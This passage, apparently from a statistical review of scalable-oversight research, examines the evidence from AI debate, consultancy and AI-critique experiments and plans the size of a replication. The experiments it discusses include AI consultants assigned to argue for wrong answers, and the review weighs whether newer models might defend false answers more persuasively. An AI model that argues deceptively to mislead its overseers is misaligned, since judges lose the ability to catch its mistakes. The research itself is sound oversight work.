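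The data don't show that the effect differed between waves. The effect on accuracy was about 3.9 points better in wave 2 (standard error 2.2, p ≈ 0.07), and the same comparison gives p-values of about 0.15 for the two measures in log odds. An effect can be significant in one wave and not in the other without the difference between them being significant, especially when the second wave is so much smaller. Finding out whether the new instructions mattered would require randomly assigning people to the old and new versions.

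### Why the sign is still open

A preregistered secondary analysis of both waves, using a mixed-effects model, did find statistically significant harm from guidance. Between the first and last slider settings, the log odds given to the correct answer rose by 0.16 less with guidance than without it (p = 0.010). Near the average final confidence, that means giving the correct answer a probability of 76% instead of 79%.

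This p-value is probably too low, because the model accounts for differences in people's starting log odds but not in how much they improve. The simpler test in the last row of the table above compares each person's average improvement, so it does account for differences in improvement. It gives almost the same effect, −0.17, but the standard error is about 0.09 instead of 0.06, and the p-value is 0.09.

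Both analyses lean towards harm, and neither supports a benefit. In an exploratory analysis, guidance made people move less towards the model's answer when that answer was right (p = 0.028), but not when it was wrong. If this result holds, guidance could do harm by creating doubt without helping people direct it at the model's mistakes. Still, a loss of about one point could easily disappear with better guidance or different questions.

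It is even less clear whether reading the AI's answer helped people. Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did online research without seeing an AI answer or guidance. Their average accuracy was 73%, almost the same as in the other groups, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The researchers call this a surprising strength of self-directed research. But the ten were not randomly assigned, and their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, so their average has a standard error of nearly four points. The true effect of seeing the AI's answer could be a gain or a loss of up to about nine points.

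### AI critiques shown to human evaluators

Other experiments give people AI-written criticism of the work they are checking. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers recorded the planted flaw. People who saw eight AI-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who saw none.

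The paper gives each figure an error of ±5 points, which is one standard error, not the 95% interval many readers would take it for. If the two arms are independent, the 18-point gain has a standard error of about 7.1 points and a p-value of about 0.01. The true standard error may be smaller, because people in both arms checked the same summaries.

With a standard error of 7.1 points, a gain must be about 14 points to be significant. If the true gain were ten points, significant results would exaggerate it 1.8-fold on average. If it were five points, they would exaggerate it 3.4-fold, and 3.5% of them would have the wrong sign. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten points shrinks the 18-point gain to 12 points, and one with a standard deviation of five shrinks it to 6. The wider prior seems more reasonable, since a critique can point out a flaw that the reader has missed.

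In the same experiment, Saunders and colleagues also measured whether critiques led people to valid flaws that the writers had not planted. They list this among their findings, with an average of 0.24 such flaws per summary with critiques and 0.18 without. The standard errors are 0.06 and 0.05, so the p-value for the difference is about 0.4, and the true difference could have either sign.

The researchers first tried a different task, in which people compared two answers. Critiques written by people improved performance significantly, but the improvements from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. They dropped the task because observing effects took too much effort and labelling. They chose flaw-finding partly because they expected it to show the effect of assistance most easily, and they used longer texts to make the effect larger. The 18-point estimate therefore comes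 from a favourable setting, although these choices don't bias it for the task they used. Their earlier attempt to measure gains in judging was inconclusive.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had reviewers critique computer code, either alone or starting from comments by CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to find bugs. Reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Other reviewers then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them, and preferred those by people with CriticGPT to those by people alone 60.4% of the time.

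The paper gives a 69% interval for this figure, from 58.0% to 62.8%, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. A 95% interval would run from about 56% to 65%. The result is more than four standard errors from an even split, so the significance filter can have inflated it only slightly. Even if the true preference were 55%, significant results from a study this precise would exaggerate its distance from 50% by a factor of only 1.35 on average.

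However, a preferred review does not necessarily lead to a more accurate verdict. Reviews by CriticGPT alone beat reviews by people alone 62.8% of the time, about as often as reviews by people with CriticGPT did. Adding a person led to fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, but did not clearly make the reviews more popular.

McAleese and colleagues also measured accuracy directly, in experiments described in an appendix. Reviewers saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic produced a small, non-significant improvement. The researchers called the results broadly negative and suspected that the critic could not spot the bugs in solutions to such hard problems. The strong result in the main paper therefore concerns the quality of reviews, and the effect on judges'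 accuracy is uncertain.

### Experts grading long AI work

It is hard to find randomised tests of whether AI help makes experts more accurate at grading long work by AI agents. Most recent studies instead have experts grade a small sample to check an automated judge.

*EduPanel* (2026) comes closer, although its experts rated teaching videos, not work by agents. They rated each video without help and then again with AI assistance, and were more accurate the second time. But no group rated the videos twice without assistance, so the experts may have improved only because they had seen the videos before or had become used to the rating scale. The paper acknowledges this.

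Another problem is that a single researcher decided the correct ratings and took the AI's comments into account. Experts who moved towards the AI's view could appear more accurate even where the AI was wrong. The researchers also compared ratings with a consensus of people who had not used AI, which reduces this concern. Testing more videos would not solve either problem, because neither is random error.

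The grading studies show how many episodes a new experiment might have. In Im (2026), *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two people independently labelled 120 agent episodes and then resolved their disagreements. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts each labelled 100 episodes, 20 from each of five agent set-ups. Neither study tested assistance, and both sets are large for expert grading.

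Suppose researchers used Im's 120 episodes to test an AI assistant, with 60 in each arm and a different judge for every episode. If help raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the standard error of the gain would be 7.8 points and power would be about 25%. Significant results would overstate the gain twofold on average. If help raised accuracy only to 75%, power would fall to 9%, significant results would overstate the gain 3.9-fold on average, and about 5% of them would wrongly indicate that the assistant lowered accuracy.

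## What replications have found and what a new one would show

A **direct replication** repeats an experiment as closely as possible with new data, so a different result points to chance or bias in one of the studies. A **conceptual replication** tests the same idea with other materials, judges or models. It can show how widely a finding holds, but a disappointing result may only mean the new setting is different. Debate research has several conceptual replications and one small rerun of an original experiment's code.

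### A rerun with 40 questions

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, used the code that Khan and colleagues published with their 2024 experiment. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, including the judge, and Fleming tested each protocol on 40 questions about stories the judge could not read. The run took about four hours and cost around $60.

| Protocol | Correct verdicts out of 40 | Accuracy |
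|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 16 | 40% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% |
| Consultant arguing for the correct answer | 39 | 97.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Interactive debate | 30 | 75% |
| Judge alone, with the story | 34 | 85% |

Fleming had predicted that debate would add at least 20 points to the accuracy of a judge working alone without the story. It added 42.5 points, with a standard error of about 10, so this part of the original finding held up easily.

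Fleming's post understates the average accuracy of consultancy. It gives 57.5%, based on 46 correct verdicts and 28 wrong ones, but those add up to only 74 of the 80 consultancies. The separate counts of 13 and 39 correct verdicts add up to 52, or 65%. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore 17.5 points instead of 25. If the verdicts are independent, the lead has a standard error of about 7.2 points and a p-value of about 0.015. In the original experiment, the best AI judge did 22 points better with debate than with consultancy, which is well within random error of Fleming's result.

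Fleming also notes that interactive debate scored 7.5 points below ordinary debate, and suggests that a judge's questions help only when the debaters are more persuasive. But the gap is three verdicts, and the 95% interval for ordinary debate's lead runs from about −10 to +25 points, so 40 questions are too few to show which form of debate is better.

The rerun differs from the original in two important ways. Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments each time, while Fleming used the first one the model wrote. Fleming also used the same model for the judge and the debaters, so the judge's only disadvantage was not having read the story. The rerun therefore supports the finding for AI judges that cannot see the text, but adds no evidence about human judges.

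As in the COVID-19 study, debate's lead depends on how often the consultant lies. The judge believed the consultant 97.5% of the time when it was right and 67.5% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, a consultant that argued for the correct answer in 77% of cases would have given the judge the same accuracy as debate.

### More tasks with AI judges

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger conceptual replication, with nine tasks, 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the experts who argued, and four models of different strengths served as judges. Three tasks had a source text that only the experts could read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had all the information the experts had.

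Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task, which is the best evidence that its advantage is not limited to one set of stories. Results for individual tasks are noisy because each task has only 128 questions, so the standard error of a difference is up to about 6 points. Pooling the five text tasks without a hidden source gives 640 questions and lowers the standard error to about 2.6 points.

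Debate had mixed results compared with having judges answer the question themselves. When the source text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate (p = 0.037), which is weak evidence of a benefit because four judges were tested. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges both did worse with debate.

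Kenton and colleagues also let the experts choose which answer to argue for. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were then more accurate with a single consultant than with debate, because the consultant was usually right and the judge usually believed it. Debate protected judges better when the expert had chosen the wrong answer. A developer who wants to catch a model's mistakes may care more about this protection than about average accuracy.

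Khan and colleagues reported that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction, and on tasks without a hidden text the debater made little difference. Picking the most persuasive of four candidate arguments did not noticeably improve accuracy either. This agrees with Fleming's rerun, where debate worked well without that step.

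Differences between the two teams' methods could explain part of the gap. When Khan and colleagues showed a debate in only one order, they always put the correct answer first, while Kenton and colleagues randomised the order. The teams also chose the most persuasive argument by different methods. But even with identical methods, one would expect a smaller effect after a striking first result.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with open consultancy as the baseline. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions accepted by the judge by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions rejected stayed roughly the same. Judges did just as well when the researchers removed the rebuttals and left a single critique.

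Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one, and they report that Khan and colleagues found none either. For AI judges, most of debate's benefit seems to come from simply hearing a second opinion. It would be worth knowing whether this is also true of people, because single critiques are much cheaper to test than multi-round debates.

### New tests with human judges

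No direct replication of the 2023 or 2024 experiments with human judges appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is a conceptual replication on a new subject. So is the experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments.

The latter study differs from the earlier ones in almost every detail. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, no source text was hidden, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Debate's 8.9-point gain over consultancy comes from 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. The gain has a standard error of 7.6 points and a p-value of about 0.24. A study with that standard error has 26% power if the true gain is ten points and 10% power if it is five points.

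The result could be called a success if it were measured by improvement instead of final scores. The debate group happened to start much lower than the consultancy group, at 41.3% compared with 51.25%, and improved by 16.3 points while the consultancy group fell by 2.5. The published counts of changed verdicts give this 18.8-point difference a standard error of about 8.8 points and a p-value of about 0.03. But measuring improvement probably overstates the benefit of debate, because if the debate group's low start was partly bad luck, some of its improvement would have happened without debate. Comparing final scores is biased in the other direction because it ignores the low start. The best estimate is somewhere between the two.

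The arms also differed in pay, which averaged £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, and which the researchers adjusted during the study. The result is consistent with a true gain of ten points, five points, or zero.

### How often findings replicate in other fields

Large replication projects in other fields give a rough idea of what to expect. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, Nosek, Aarts and colleagues (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had reported significant effects. The repeats were large enough that about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if the original estimates were accurate. Only 35 did, and the effects were on average half their original size.

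The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than either team's expertise did. Of the 32 results with p-values below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with 6 of the 23 between 0.02 and 0.04 and 2 of the 11 above 0.04. The 2023 debate result, with a p-value of 0.04, belongs with the weaker groups. Simple effects replicated 46% of the time, compared with 22% for claims that an effect differs between conditions or groups. The idea that debate helps people with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics is a claim of the second kind.

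The newest large project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covered 164 papers from 54 journals. About 49% replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. In about 16 of the papers, the new result was statistically significant in the opposite direction. If the true effect had been zero in every paper that failed to replicate, chance would have produced only about two such reversals. Some of the original estimates may have had the wrong sign, and some effects may differ between settings.

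Experiments with online participants resemble oversight studies more closely. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 14 of 26 findings replicated, and the average effect was 45% of its original size. Even among the 14 that replicated, effects were about 70% of their original size. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* analysed 25 studies. The replication was significant in 56% of them, but in only 28% was it both significant and compatible in size with the original effect.

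If debate's advantage shrank by as much as the average effect in these projects, a gain of ten points would become one of four or five. Two differences suggest it would shrink less. First, all these projects selected positive results, mostly from fields that publish few negative ones. The 2026 project estimated that about 90% of the relevant results in its source papers were significant. Debate researchers, by contrast, have published several failures. Second, debate has an obvious way to help a judge who can't see the text, whereas many psychological effects depend on subtler mechanisms.

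Unlike most psychology experiments, an oversight experiment repeated today will usually need new AI debaters, which may be better at arguing, less likely to lie or more knowledgeable. The results could therefore change in either direction even if the original estimate was exactly right. There are also only three main human experiments, so a replication rate from another field is a reason for caution but does little to predict how they would replicate.

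### What a repeat of the same size would probably find

A forecast for an experiment can start from its standard error. Suppose a team repeats the 2023 comparison of human debate with human consultancy, where the estimated gain was 10.5 points with a standard error of about 5.3. Suppose also that the new study has the same number of judged sessions and no bias, and that the team publishes it whatever it finds. Its estimate will then follow a bell curve centred on the true gain.

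| True gain (points) | Significant gain | Smaller estimate than the original | Estimate with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 54% | 3% |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | 17% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% | 35% |
| 0 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 50% |

For example, if the true gain from debate is five points, the repeat comes out negative when random error subtracts more than five points, or 0.93 standard errors, which happens in about 17% of studies. A significant gain requires random error to add about 5.5 points, which happens in about 15%. The team would therefore be slightly more likely to get a negative estimate, suggesting that debate hurts judges, than to find a significant benefit.

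The first row assumes the original estimate was almost exactly right. Even then, a repeat of the same size would fail to reach significance more often than not, because the original estimate was right at the threshold and the repeat's estimate is about equally likely to fall above or below it.

Nobody knows which row applies, but the chance that the repeat finds a significant gain can be averaged over all of them using the priors from earlier sections. With a prior centred on zero, that chance is about 38% if the spread is ten points and about 20% if it is five. With the distribution of true effects that van Zwet and colleagues estimated from medical trials, it is about 30%. They attribute disappointing replications largely to the winner's curse, which would be enough to produce one here without any misconduct, carelessness or change of models.

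### Why a non-significant repeat would not refute the original

Suppose the repeat finds a gain of five points, with the same standard error of 5.3. Its 95% interval runs from about −5.5 to +15.5 points, which includes the original estimate. Simply averaging the two studies gives a gain of 7.75 points with a p-value of 0.04. The repeat has therefore not weakened the evidence that debate helps, although many readers would conclude from its own p-value of about 0.35 that the finding had failed to replicate.

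So the same replication fails by one standard and succeeds by two others. In practice, when the 2026 project applied 13 measures of success to its replications, the share that succeeded ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the measure.

The table shows that a non-significant result would reveal little. A repeat would fail to find a significant gain 97.5% of the time if debate makes no difference and 85% of the time if debate adds five points, so a failure would barely help to distinguish the two. Someone who thought them equally likely beforehand should afterwards put the probability of no difference at about 53%, or about 64% if the alternative were a gain of ten points.

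The size of the new estimate is more informative than whether it is significant. But because both studies contain random error, the new estimate would differ significantly from the original gain of 10.5 points only if it were at least 14.8 points lower, which would be a loss of more than four points. A repeat that found no difference between debate and consultancy would therefore still be statistically compatible with the original result.

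Simple averaging keeps half of any bias that selection for significance gave the original estimate. van Aert and van Assen (2017), in *Examining reproducibility in psychology*, developed a method that corrects the original for this selection before combining it with the replication. After this correction, an original result as close to the significance threshold as this one adds very little evidence in debate's favour. If researchers would have published the original result even if it had not been significant, as seems likely for the 2023 study, the method overcorrects and simple averaging is more accurate.

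Nosek and colleagues similarly argued from their 100 replications that a single failed replication does not show that the original result was a false positive, and that even a successful one does not show that the theory behind the result is correct.

### A study large enough to settle the matter

A useful replication has to be much larger than the original. The number of independent verdicts per arm for 80% power is

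n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies in the two arms and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance threshold with the required power. Judges in the 2023 study were right in 74% of human consultancies. With that as the baseline:

| Accuracy with debate | Verdicts per arm, 80% power | Verdicts per arm, 90% power | Matched pairs, 80% power |
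|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 260 | 340 | 180 |
| 79% | 1,120 | 1,510 | 790 |
| 76% | 7,350 | 9,850 | 5,150 |

The last column assumes that both arms use the same questions and that the paired verdicts have a correlation of 0.3. This pairing lowers the number of verdicts needed, but grouping several verdicts under each question raises it. If each arm has its own questions, with four verdicts per question and a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same question, the number needed rises from 1,120 to about 1,460.

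Planning a replication around a gain of five points is safer than planning around the published gain of ten, which would require only 260 verdicts per arm. If the true gain is five points, a study of that size has only 27% power, and its significant results would exaggerate the gain 1.9-fold on average. No realistic experiment with people could reliably detect a gain of two points, which may be too small to justify adding a second debater anyway.

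The verdicts also have to cover enough questions, and those questions should be new. Suppose debate's benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions. With the 47 questions of the 2024 experiment, this variation alone would produce a standard error of 2.2 points, and the power to detect a five-point gain could not exceed about 63%, however many people judged. With 200 questions, the variation would contribute only 1.1 points to the standard error.

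The cost of a new experiment would be fairly low if AI systems did the arguing. Collecting 2,240 verdicts would cost about £10,000 at the roughly £4.50 per verdict that Recchia and colleagues paid in their first experiment, though longer debates would cost more. Debates between people would take about two hours of people's time per session, or some 4,500 hours for 2,240 sessions.

A larger sample does not remove bias, so a new study should also avoid the known problems of the earlier ones. It should assign judges to debate or consultancy at random, unlike the COVID-19 study, and run both arms over the same weeks, unlike the 2023 study. Judges in both arms should get the same pay and training. The researchers should set the main comparison, the exclusions and the number of verdicts in advance.

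Liu and colleagues preregistered a plan to release their study to 20 people and then open it to the other 380. This allows a technical check without letting the researchers stop early because the results look good. They later listed every departure from the plan, including halving the bonus for a correct verdict to 50 cents to save money and dropping a planned comparison between people and AI judges.

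The study would be more useful with open consultancy as a third arm. It has to include assigned consultancy, the original baseline, but open consultancy would be a harder test. The third arm would need about as many verdicts as the other two.

### What each outcome would imply

With 1,120 independent verdicts per arm, the standard error is about 1.8 points and the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. That is narrow enough to distinguish between results that a small study could not separate.

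An estimate near ten points, with an interval from about 6.5 to 13.5, would mean that the published gains were roughly right for this comparison. An estimate near five, with an interval from 1.5 to 8.5, would confirm that debate helps and that the original overstated the gain about twofold. Journalists would probably call that a successful replication, but the overstatement would matter more to anyone deciding whether debate is worth using.

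An estimate near two would be the hardest to interpret, because the interval from −1.5 to 5.5 would rule out a ten-point gain but leave open whether debate helps slightly or not at all. An estimate near zero would also rule out a five-point gain. If debate makes no difference, the study has about an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point gain, so it is as good at ruling out a useful benefit as at detecting one. This is its main advantage over a small replication, whose null result would rule out almost nothing.

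If debate did significantly worse than consultancy, by more than about 3.5 points, either the original estimate had the wrong sign or something had changed. A sign error is unlikely, since three earlier studies with human judges all favoured debate, so a change in the debaters would be a better explanation. A newer model might be much better at defending a false answer in a debate, or so reluctant to lie that judges easily spot its false answers when it acts as a consultant.

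A new team can separate these explanations by reusing old debates. In one version of the 2024 experiment, people read finished transcripts, and the team could show some of these to its own judges alongside debates and consultancies by current models. If the old transcripts still produced a gain of about ten points and the new ones did not, the change of models would be the likely cause. If neither produced much of a gain, the original result probably came from chance in the judges' verdicts. The old transcripts cover only 47 questions, so this check could detect a gain of ten points but would be unreliable for a gain of five.
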